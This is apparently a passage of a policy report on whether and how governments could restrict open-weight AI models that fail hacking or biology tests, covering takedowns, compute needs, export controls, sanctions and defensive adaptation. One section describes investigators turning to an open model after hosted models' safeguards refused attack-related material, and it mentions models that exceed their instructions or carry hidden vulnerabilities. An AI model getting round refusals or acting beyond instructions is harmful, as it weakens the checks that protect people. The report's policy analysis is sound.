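Hugging Face is an American company, so an American order to remove a model would be easy to enforce. Much of the software for running open-weight models downloads the files from Hugging Face automatically when a user types the model's name, so removal would stop beginners from getting the model that way.

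The site would then have to stop users from uploading the model again. It can recognise exact copies by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But any change to the weights, such as compression or fine-tuning, produces a different hash, and developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. To find altered copies, the site would have to compare the weights or rely on uploaders to state where a model came from.

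Other sites would still have the files. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face where the US cannot in practice enforce an order, and users can share files directly, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. An order is therefore most effective in the first hours after publication, while there are few copies. A government would need to have the order drafted and know whom to call at each site before the release.

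### Companies that build on the model

American companies already use Chinese models widely. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committees spent seven months investigating three of these companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot.

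These companies have offices, customers and lawyers in the US, so they would obey a ban. Whether that would make anyone safer depends on why the model failed its test. If it failed because it could help criminals break into networks, removing it from Airbnb's customer support would do almost nothing to stop them. If it failed because it exceeds its instructions or contains a hidden vulnerability, the companies that give it access to their systems are the ones to restrict. Companies would also need time to switch, because any that had trained a product on top of the banned model would have to repeat that work on another one.

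### What it takes to run Kimi K3

A government has more control over very large models, because few people own computers that can run them. The size of a model's files depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each, a common format. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can download that in about three hours, so the download is no great obstacle for a university, a company or even a household with a fast connection.

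Running the model is harder. To answer at a useful speed, the weights normally have to fit in the memory of the AI chips. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the user needs three servers for the weights alone. The model also needs working memory to keep track of each conversation. A high-end gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need 44 of them just to hold the weights.

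Three such servers would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, so most people who want to run Kimi K3 have to rent. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 24 chips cost $72 an hour. A criminal gang can afford that for a day, but the rental company knows how the gang pays and can close its account.

Large cloud providers can easily remove Kimi K3 from their catalogues of ready-to-use models. It is harder to stop a customer from installing the model on rented servers. Twenty-four chips are a small order for a large provider, which does not normally inspect what its customers run. Businesses would object if it did, because they keep confidential data on its servers. In practice, a provider would have to rely on its contract terms, identity checks and reports of attacks from its servers. A gang might evade all three by using stolen payment details or a foreign provider.

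Compression and smaller models make cloud controls less useful:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Servers of eight 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 0.7 TB | 1.6 hours | 2 |
| GLM-5.4 (750 billion parameters) | 4 | 375 GB | 50 minutes | 1 (five chips are enough) |
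| Qwen4-35B-A3B (about 35 billion) | 4 | 17.5 GB | 2.3 minutes | None (one gaming card is enough) |

Compressing a model to 2 bits usually makes it noticeably worse, so evaluators should test whether it keeps the dangerous skill. Chips with more memory also reduce the number needed to run a model, without the loss of quality. Some newer Nvidia chips hold 288 gigabytes each, and one server with eight of them could hold the 4-bit version of Kimi K3. A user can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper but gives slow answers. The slowness is a serious drawback for an attack that takes millions of tokens, but less so for a few questions about a pathogen.

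Smaller models are probably the greater problem. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.4, claims that it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), though a model that matches larger ones on general tests may still be worse at hacking. Anyone with access to Kimi K3 can also train a smaller model on its answers. If the smaller model keeps enough of the dangerous skill, people can run it on machines that no cloud provider controls. Officials should therefore treat a failed model's large size as a temporary advantage, lasting perhaps several months.

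### What the US had adopted by December 2026

No American law bans private use of a published model because it failed a dangerous-capability test. The measures that come closest mostly concern data security, trade or competition with China.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal systems | In force | Agencies and contractors must stop using them; other private use is legal |
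| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | None, but later models may be delayed |
| Licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models | Rescinded on 19 November, after a period without enforcement | None |
| Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Approved by an interagency panel, then held back | None |
| Sanctions over the copying of American models | Threatened in July | Would cut payments to developers |
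| Wider bans on Chinese models in government | In bills before Congress | Would cover agencies and suppliers |
| Ban in high-risk critical infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairmen in November | Would cover operators of that infrastructure |

### Export rules

The US came closest to controlling weights themselves in January 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one, so each more powerful open release would have narrowed the rule's scope. The department did not think any model yet met the rule's conditions.

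The rule extended to weights trained abroad on American chips. As written, it could have covered an unpublished Chinese model, but the developer could avoid it by publishing the weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July 2026. The rule issued in November 2026 removed that text, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

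General export law is no more help, because freely published software mostly falls outside the export regulations (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). The June 2026 directive against Anthropic worked because one American company controlled the servers, but no single company controls the servers that run published weights.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are a better chokepoint than files, since factories make a limited number of them and a data centre is hard to hide. The November rule uses them in this way. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The units multiply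 a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H100, a common 80-gigabyte chip, this comes to about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running Kimi K3 takes 24 chips of this size, and the threshold is more than thirty times that number. The rule is aimed at companies that train models, and it does not cover an American or European criminal who rents 24 chips. It counts data centres together if they are linked to operate as one, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by splitting its training between sites.

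The rule may considerably delay the next generation of models. Moonshot's major releases now come about six months apart, but the gap could grow to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The department will decide case by case, so Moonshot may keep part of its access.

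How long the effect lasts depends partly on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Stout regards chip controls as expensive speed bumps that push Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. A year's delay would still help the people who protect hospitals and power grids. But the rule depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on test results, so a Chinese developer gains nothing under it by making a safer model.

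The rule may also face the objection raised against the June directive, that existing law does not cover remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it the power to restrict such access.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies that American exporters may not supply with controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. It does not restrict what Americans can obtain from those companies, so an American can still legally download a listed company's published models.

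A listing does little to restrict a published model, as Z.ai's case shows. The Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025, but CAISI, part of the same department, could still download GLM-5.2 in 2026. By October, Z.ai was also offering its products through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

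A listing can still make it harder for a developer to get chips for its next model, but how much harder depends on the listing's terms. In November 2026 the department listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of diverting chips to China, without the usual extra designation that extends the ban to more foreign-made goods. A former official thought this left the listing almost no effect, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that other rules already cover the most advanced chips wherever they are made.

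*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could consider Entity List designations and sanctions over such copying. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from copying. As of mid-October, the government had listed no one over the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

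### Emergency powers and sanctions

Sanctions would go further than a listing. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign company and freeze its US assets. If he sanctioned Moonshot, American customers could no longer pay for its hosted service, and American cloud providers could not share revenue with it. The company would then have less money for its next model. Sanctions would do less harm to a developer whose customers are mostly Chinese, and people who use the free weights would lose nothing.

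The same act stops the president from using these powers against "informational materials". Congress wanted Americans to be able to exchange books, films and news even with sanctioned countries, and the exemption applies to any format or medium. In 2020 courts relied on the exemption to block parts of President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok.

It is unclear whether the exemption for informational materials covers model weights. A download site could argue that weights are information in numerical form, which people publish, copy and study. The government could answer that people mostly run them to get work done, as they would a machine. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might well suspend a ban while it considered them. If the government wants quick results, it would do better to sanction payments and services, where the exemption is harder to invoke, than to ban copying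 a free file.

### Supply-chain rules and the Kaspersky ban

The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies from countries it regards as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. It first used these rules to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned those of Kaspersky, a Russian company that sold antivirus software in the US. The department thought the Russian government could use the software to collect Americans' data or install malicious code. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. People who already had the software could legally keep using it.

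The ban worked well because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so the remaining copies became less useful every week. A model's weights, however, keep working without any contact with the developer. A similar order against Kimi K3 would stop American companies from supplying it, but existing copies would lose none of their hacking ability.

The department's 2025 rule on connected cars is a closer precedent for restricting companies that build on a model. Starting with the 2027 model year, it bars the sale of cars containing certain Chinese or Russian software, even if the carmaker did not write the software. An equivalent rule for AI could bar the sale of products built on a named model. The department would have to define how much of the original model a product may contain, and companies would need records of where their models came from.

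These supply-chain powers come from the same 1977 act as sanctions, so the same exemption would apply to an order against the files themselves. Stout, who opposes banning open models, thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court.

### Free speech

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are less like ordinary speech, since nobody can learn what their author thinks by reading the numbers. But researchers publish and study weights, and a court could find that a ban on sharing them restricts speech.

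Congress might restrict published weights with a law like the one it passed on TikTok in 2024. That law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app while its Chinese owner controlled it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted that Congress was trying to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a purpose unrelated to what people said on the app.

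A ban based on a failed hacking test would also have a purpose unrelated to opinions. CAISI has found that Chinese models tend to follow the views of the Chinese Communist Party, according to Just Security, and a ban that cited this finding would be much easier to challenge in court. The government would also have to show that its ban did some good. A challenger would point out that foreign sites still offered the same files, so evidence of how many people the ban would stop from getting them could matter as much as the test result.

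### Procurement bans

A government can refuse to buy a product without raising most of these difficulties. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The order became public only in October. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders with narrower definitions, as Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains.

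Standard contract terms also require a civilian agency's contractor to check whether it or a subcontractor supplied or used DeepSeek products under the contract. If so, the contractor must report this within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A large contractor may find it simpler to stop using the model entirely than to keep government work separate. Other private companies and individuals can still use it.

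The department's stated reasons were DeepSeek's servers in China, its collection of personal data and flaws in its iPhone app. These have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Most of these problems disappear when an agency runs the weights on its own machines, though the order does not exempt such use. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models.

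The procedure gives a developer some protection. The council that recommends such an order must notify the company, which has 30 days to respond and can later appeal to a federal court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The law behind the procedure grew out of a 2017 order removing Kaspersky from federal systems. The ban on Kaspersky's sales to the public came seven years later, so a procurement ban may be the first step towards a wider one.

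Congress is considering broader bans. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar agencies from buying models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to Zhou, the section also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training on their answers. That definition covers renamed copies, but it will be hard to prove that a small model learned from a particular large one. Negotiators had not released the final bill by 4 December, when Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the bill would probably include tougher limits on chip sales to China.

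### Whether to ban models that fail

The main argument for going beyond procurement comes from MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He opposes banning open-weight models as a class but thinks a safety review is ineffective unless failing it leads to a ban. He acknowledges that some people would still get a banned model, but argues that they would normally need a site like Hugging Face to download it or a company like Amazon to run it, and both are subject to American law. He thinks a ban would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as other things sold on the dark web.

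MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, making the usual objection to a ban. Peng says published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy answers that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments ban copyright infringement and child abuse imagery even though some people break those laws.

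Guns are a weak comparison because, unlike model weights, they can't be copied in three hours at almost no cost. Child abuse imagery is closer because it also consists of files, and platforms remove a great deal of it. But it has no legitimate use, so removing it doesn't harm honest people, whereas a model that fails a hacking test may also be good at finding faults that need repair.

Much depends on who the attackers are. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for a serious attack, and a ban mostly stops those with little skill. The figures here are invented:

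| Attackers | Number | Chance of success with the model | Share the ban stops | Expected successes without a ban | Expected successes with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90 | 1% | 80% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Skilled | 10 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| All | 100 | – | 73% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The ban stops 73% of the attackers but prevents only about a quarter of the successful attacks, because the people it misses are the most capable. This supports Peng. But if the model gave novices a 10% chance of success, expected successes without a ban would rise to 12, and the ban would prevent 7.5 of them, or more than 60%. So MacCarthy's argument becomes stronger as models do more of the work. An official would learn more about the value of a ban from a test that measures how much a model helps novices than from one that measures only what experts can do with it.

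The ban would also have to work for cloud providers, and MacCarthy is too optimistic about this. Although providers can easily stop offering a model themselves, they cannot easily tell when a customer is running it. He recognises that offshore companies and servers are a larger gap, and that closing it would require governments to cooperate.

Industry has mostly opposed restrictions. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the US against broad restrictions on open models. Just Security points out that the letter did not mention China. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells and Microsoft rents out the chips that run these models. MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign went too far when it helped get open models exempted from the White House's testing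 programme. But his proposed ban would cover only models that fail a published test, so the letter's warning against broad restrictions does not directly contradict it.

### What a ban would cost defenders

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is the best evidence so far that a ban would have drawbacks. Its staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by OpenAI's models. They first tried leading hosted models, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave its machines. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight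 AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company's account that this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

This is one incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models, and GLM-5.2 had not failed an official test. But GLM-5.2 could do this work partly because it contained a lot of information about attacks and did not refuse to discuss them, and a strict cyber threshold would exclude models for those same qualities. If a ban had removed GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have needed a weaker model or special permission from an American developer in the middle of an emergency.

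A government could avoid much of the harm from banning a published model by letting hospitals, security companies and researchers keep and run it. This exemption would add little risk because attackers can already get the files elsewhere, whereas each extra copy of a closed model makes a leak more likely. The government should approve these organisations before they need the model, and ask developers of hosted models to approve them in advance for access to unrestricted versions.

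A ban should also end if it stops working. The government could check every few months whether the model is still easy to find, whether investigators see it in real attacks, and whether an equally capable model is freely available.

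## Preparing defences against a model that stays available

When a government can't take a dangerous model out of circulation, it can still reduce the harm people do with it. A hospital with tested backups loses less to a ransomware attack, whichever model the attackers used. Such defences also remain useful when the next model appears, whereas each new model needs a new ban.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

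Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues call this approach adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). It covers any measure that reduces the expected harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They compare it to climate adaptation, which prepares society for the warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

The case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 required at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a model with any given capability. A government that relied only on controlling developers would eventually have to supervise small firms and perhaps individuals.

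The framework follows a chain of events. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three links. In the paper's main example, a criminal uses a model to write spear phishing messages (emails tailored to trick a particular person) and so get into a company's network. If the company makes weapons, the measures might be:

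- **Avoid.** The company makes the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details out of public view. The threat of prosecution may also put some criminals off.
- **Defend.** The criminal sends the emails anyway, and the company reduces the chance that they work. It trains staff, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
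- **Remedy.** The criminal gets in and sells the files to a foreign state. The company has planted false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't rely on them. The government gives employees who know what the documents leave out good reasons not to work for the buyer.

These measures don't require knowing which model wrote the emails or where its developer is, so they work equally well against open-weight models. But Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one is effective. For attacks on infrastructure, they list information-sharing networks, AI-assisted defence, spare capacity and rapid repair plans, without ranking them. An official choosing between them needs to know how much time there is and how long each one takes.

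### A failed test as advance warning

The strongest capabilities have so far mostly appeared in hosted models first. A hosted model's failure in a test is therefore also a sign that an open-weight model may soon have the same capability. The agency should pass the result to the people who will have to prepare defences, even if the hosted model's safeguards are good enough for it to stay on sale.

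The open-weight lag determines how long they have. Epoch AI estimates it at about 4 months, UK AISI's figure for hacking is 4 to 7 months, and later estimates go up to nine. These differ for several reasons:

- **The tests.** Epoch AI compares models' general ability across many benchmarks, while UK AISI looked only at hacking. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, so a model may seem closer to the frontier on those than on tests it has never met.
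- **The starting point.** Mythos Preview went only to vetted organisations. An estimate that includes such models starts the clock earlier than one that counts only models the public can use.
- **What counts as catching up.** An open-weight model may succeed at a task once long before it succeeds as often as the hosted model does.
- **Sudden jumps.** Hosted models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026. Until an open-weight model matches that jump, the measured lag grows by a month every month, even if open-weight developers are working as fast as before.

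In one case, open-weight models lagged hosted models by about 15 weeks, slightly less than the lowest current estimate. Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July, and Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. But Kimi K3 was far less reliable at this attack than the best hosted models, and open-weight models had still not caught up in browser exploits.

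An agency should estimate the lag separately for each capability and plan on a figure near the low end, because guessing too low only makes defenders spend money a few months early, while guessing too high leaves them unprepared when the weights come out. Even the low figure assumes that nobody steals the hosted model's weights, since a theft would end the warning period at once. Testing hosted models before their release lengthens that period.

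### What defenders achieved with early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders can do with a head start. Its members began using Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic says that by late May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, and that 75 (about 14%) had been fixed. A fix took two weeks on average. Some reports were recent, so the share would have risen later, but many maintainers are volunteers and can check only a limited number of reports each week. These are Anthropic's own figures about a product it sells.

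Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did better. Its April release fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got the fixes without doing anything.

Other organisations take much longer to install a fix. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that they took about 55 days to repair half of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit during such a delay. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, and NHS Digital, which ran the English health service's central computer systems, had told hospitals to install it. The attack came 59 days later, on 12 May, and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts.

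British organisations may still be slow to strengthen their defences. According to *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, "tech on the cheap" has left them with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It has also started a scheme in which approved companies test critical organisations' defences with realistic attacks, which should show whether the fixes managers think they have installed are in place.

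Publishing a fix also creates some risk for anyone who installs it late. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and a capable model makes that quicker. Software makers can reduce the risk by updating their products automatically and by warning hospitals and power companies before publishing the details.

### How much time is left

The time defenders have to spare is:

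time to spare = open-weight lag − (time to inform defenders + time to write fixes + time to install them)

The table applies this to three kinds of system. The figures for company servers are Anthropic's average of 14 days for a fix, Verizon's 55 days for installation, and an assumed 14 days to inform defenders. The other two rows are illustrative.

| System | Inform | Write fix | Install | Total | To spare with Kimi K3's lag (105 days) | To spare with a nine-month lag (270 days) |
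|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days | 28 days | 77 days | 242 days |
| Company servers | 14 days | 14 days | 55 days | 83 days | 22 days | 187 days |
| Hospital scanner with old software | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 300 days | −195 days | −30 days |

Only about half of the vulnerabilities in company servers have been repaired after 55 days, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. The calculation also covers only one batch of vulnerabilities. If a model keeps finding more, the same few engineers have to deal with each batch in turn, and a delay in one batch delays those after it.

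Even the longest lag is too short to repair the scanner, so the hospital should protect it without waiting for a fix. It can disconnect the scanner from the internet, separate it from the rest of the network and watch for unusual traffic. These steps take days or weeks and protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. An agency that receives a bad test result should sort systems by how quickly their owners can repair them, and send different advice to owners who can't repair theirs in time.

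Delaying an open release by two months would add about 60 days to each result in the table. That would help the owners of company servers a good deal, but the hospital would still be 135 days short with Kimi K3's lag. A government should therefore find out which defenders could use the extra time before asking a developer for a delay.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Replacing encryption takes far longer than repairing an ordinary flaw. Engineers have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. Many of these methods rely on mathematical problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had discovered a way for quantum computers to attack even this kind of encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

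The discovery is theoretical. Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type the new standards use. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack fell far short of breaking current US standards. The panel advised organisations to choose the highest available security levels and continue their post-quantum migration.

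Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on AI and encryption. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption now in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the statement referred to Anthropic's work, since the NSA mentioned several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

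The same day, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and warned that delay would expose sensitive information and raise costs. Some readers took the two announcements to mean that AI had broken modern encryption. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence of this but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

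The British response was calmer. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that organisations with valuable data or critical systems should finish their most important changes by 1 January 2031, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. He did not bring the date forward, and *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the agency wanted organisations to keep to its existing timetable. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures in those systems by 2031, and to finish everything by 2035.

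Some of the work is quick. Websites encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS, and the NSA says that updating it often needs only a change of settings. The update matters because the usual way of combining old and new encryption works only with the latest version, TLS 1.3. Other steps take years. An organisation has to find every place where it uses encryption, issue new digital certificates, sign its software again and sometimes replace hardware. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be upgraded, as a hospital would with its old scanner.

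The agencies issued their warnings just over four years before the British date of January 2031. If a hosted model had found a practical attack on today's encryption, and an open-weight model could repeat it nine months later, many important systems would stay exposed for more than three years. Nothing the companies or agencies have made public suggests such an attack exists.

Weaknesses in encryption also differ from ordinary software flaws in two ways that the calculation leaves out. First, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Better encryption protects new messages but not the copies they have already taken, so the only remedy is to make that information less useful, for example by changing passwords. Second, once somebody publishes a mathematical attack, other people can use it without the model that found it, so the open-weight lag gives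 no protection.

Careful disclosure protects people in that case. Anthropic showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. A testing law could require this of any developer whose model finds a serious weakness in encryption, and could name the agency to inform. Organisations should also be able to change encryption methods without rebuilding their systems, an ability engineers call crypto-agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, regards this as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. His view is reasonable because the methods the NSA requires belong to the same lattice family as those Anthropic studied.

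In their joint statement, the agencies also treat hosted models as advance warning. They expect criminals and US adversaries to gain these capabilities and want infrastructure strengthened first, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The statement includes no deadline or technical requirements for private companies, so a bank would have to get those from the NSA's guidance or its own regulator.

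### Biology and the screening of DNA orders

A person who wants to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon still needs physical materials. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. These companies compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches and the customer has no good reason for ordering it, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities. In the terms used above, this screening is mainly a way to avoid the attack.

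Most screening has been voluntary. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline, which left researchers unsure which rules applied. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every American supplier to screen its orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024.

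The gaps in the system are well known:

- Members of the main industry group, which agree to screen, account for roughly 80% of the market. A customer can look for a supplier outside it.
- Suppliers do not routinely see one another's orders, so each may see only a small part of what a customer is assembling.
- Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on the spot, and the safeguards on these vary.
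- AI tools can redesign a protein so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the database. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft found that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

The update shows that a few months' warning can help in biology too, because suppliers can install better screening software fairly quickly. But it does little to close the other gaps, which need laws, inspections and cooperation between countries.

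Later defences take longer still. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 10 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 327 days later. Development was unusually fast and had almost unlimited money, but it still took longer than the highest current estimate of the open-weight lag. Factories then had to make billions of doses and health workers had to inject them one at a time, whereas Mozilla could send its fixes to every Firefox user at almost no extra cost.

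A bad biology result is also less specific than a bad hacking result. A hacking test can identify the program with the flaw, and its maker can start fixing it that day. A test showing that a model helps novices with laboratory procedures doesn't show which pathogen somebody might use, so vaccine developers have no specific target. Governments can make general preparations, such as storing protective masks, improving ventilation and checking sewage for unfamiliar viruses. These are all worth doing, but few can be completed in four to nine months.

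Governments should therefore start on biological defences before any model fails a test. The same reasoning supports more caution about publishing weights when the danger is biological than when it is hacking. But the evidence that current models help people with real laboratory work is weaker than the evidence on hacking, so the biological danger may be further away.

### Incident reports and liability

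Developers of open-weight models usually can't see what people do with the copies, so the incident reports that developers must file will miss most misuse of these models. Reports of that misuse have to come from victims, investigators and the companies that rent out servers. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Regulators could add a question to these notifications about whether investigators found signs of an AI model, and which one. An agency could also use the answers to check the estimated lag, by comparing the date of a test result with the date of the first real attack of that kind.

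Liability could encourage companies to take precautions, but a developer abroad is hard to sue for the same reasons it is hard to fine. Foreign courts are more willing to enforce private judgments than fines, but it is uncertain whether a Chinese court would enforce one for an American or European victim, and the case would take years.

Victims will often do better to sue a company closer to home. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases against a distributor. The rules exempt free open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but not a company that builds such software into a product and sells it. A patient injured by a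 faulty medical assistant could therefore sue the European firm that sold it, even if the model inside came from China.

Somebody harmed by a hacker has a much weaker case. They would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the model may have worked exactly as its developer intended. They may have a better case against the organisation that lost their data after failing to install a fix. This liability gives companies a reason to install fixes sooner, though damages paid by a public hospital leave it less to spend on its computers.

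### Whether defence can be affordable

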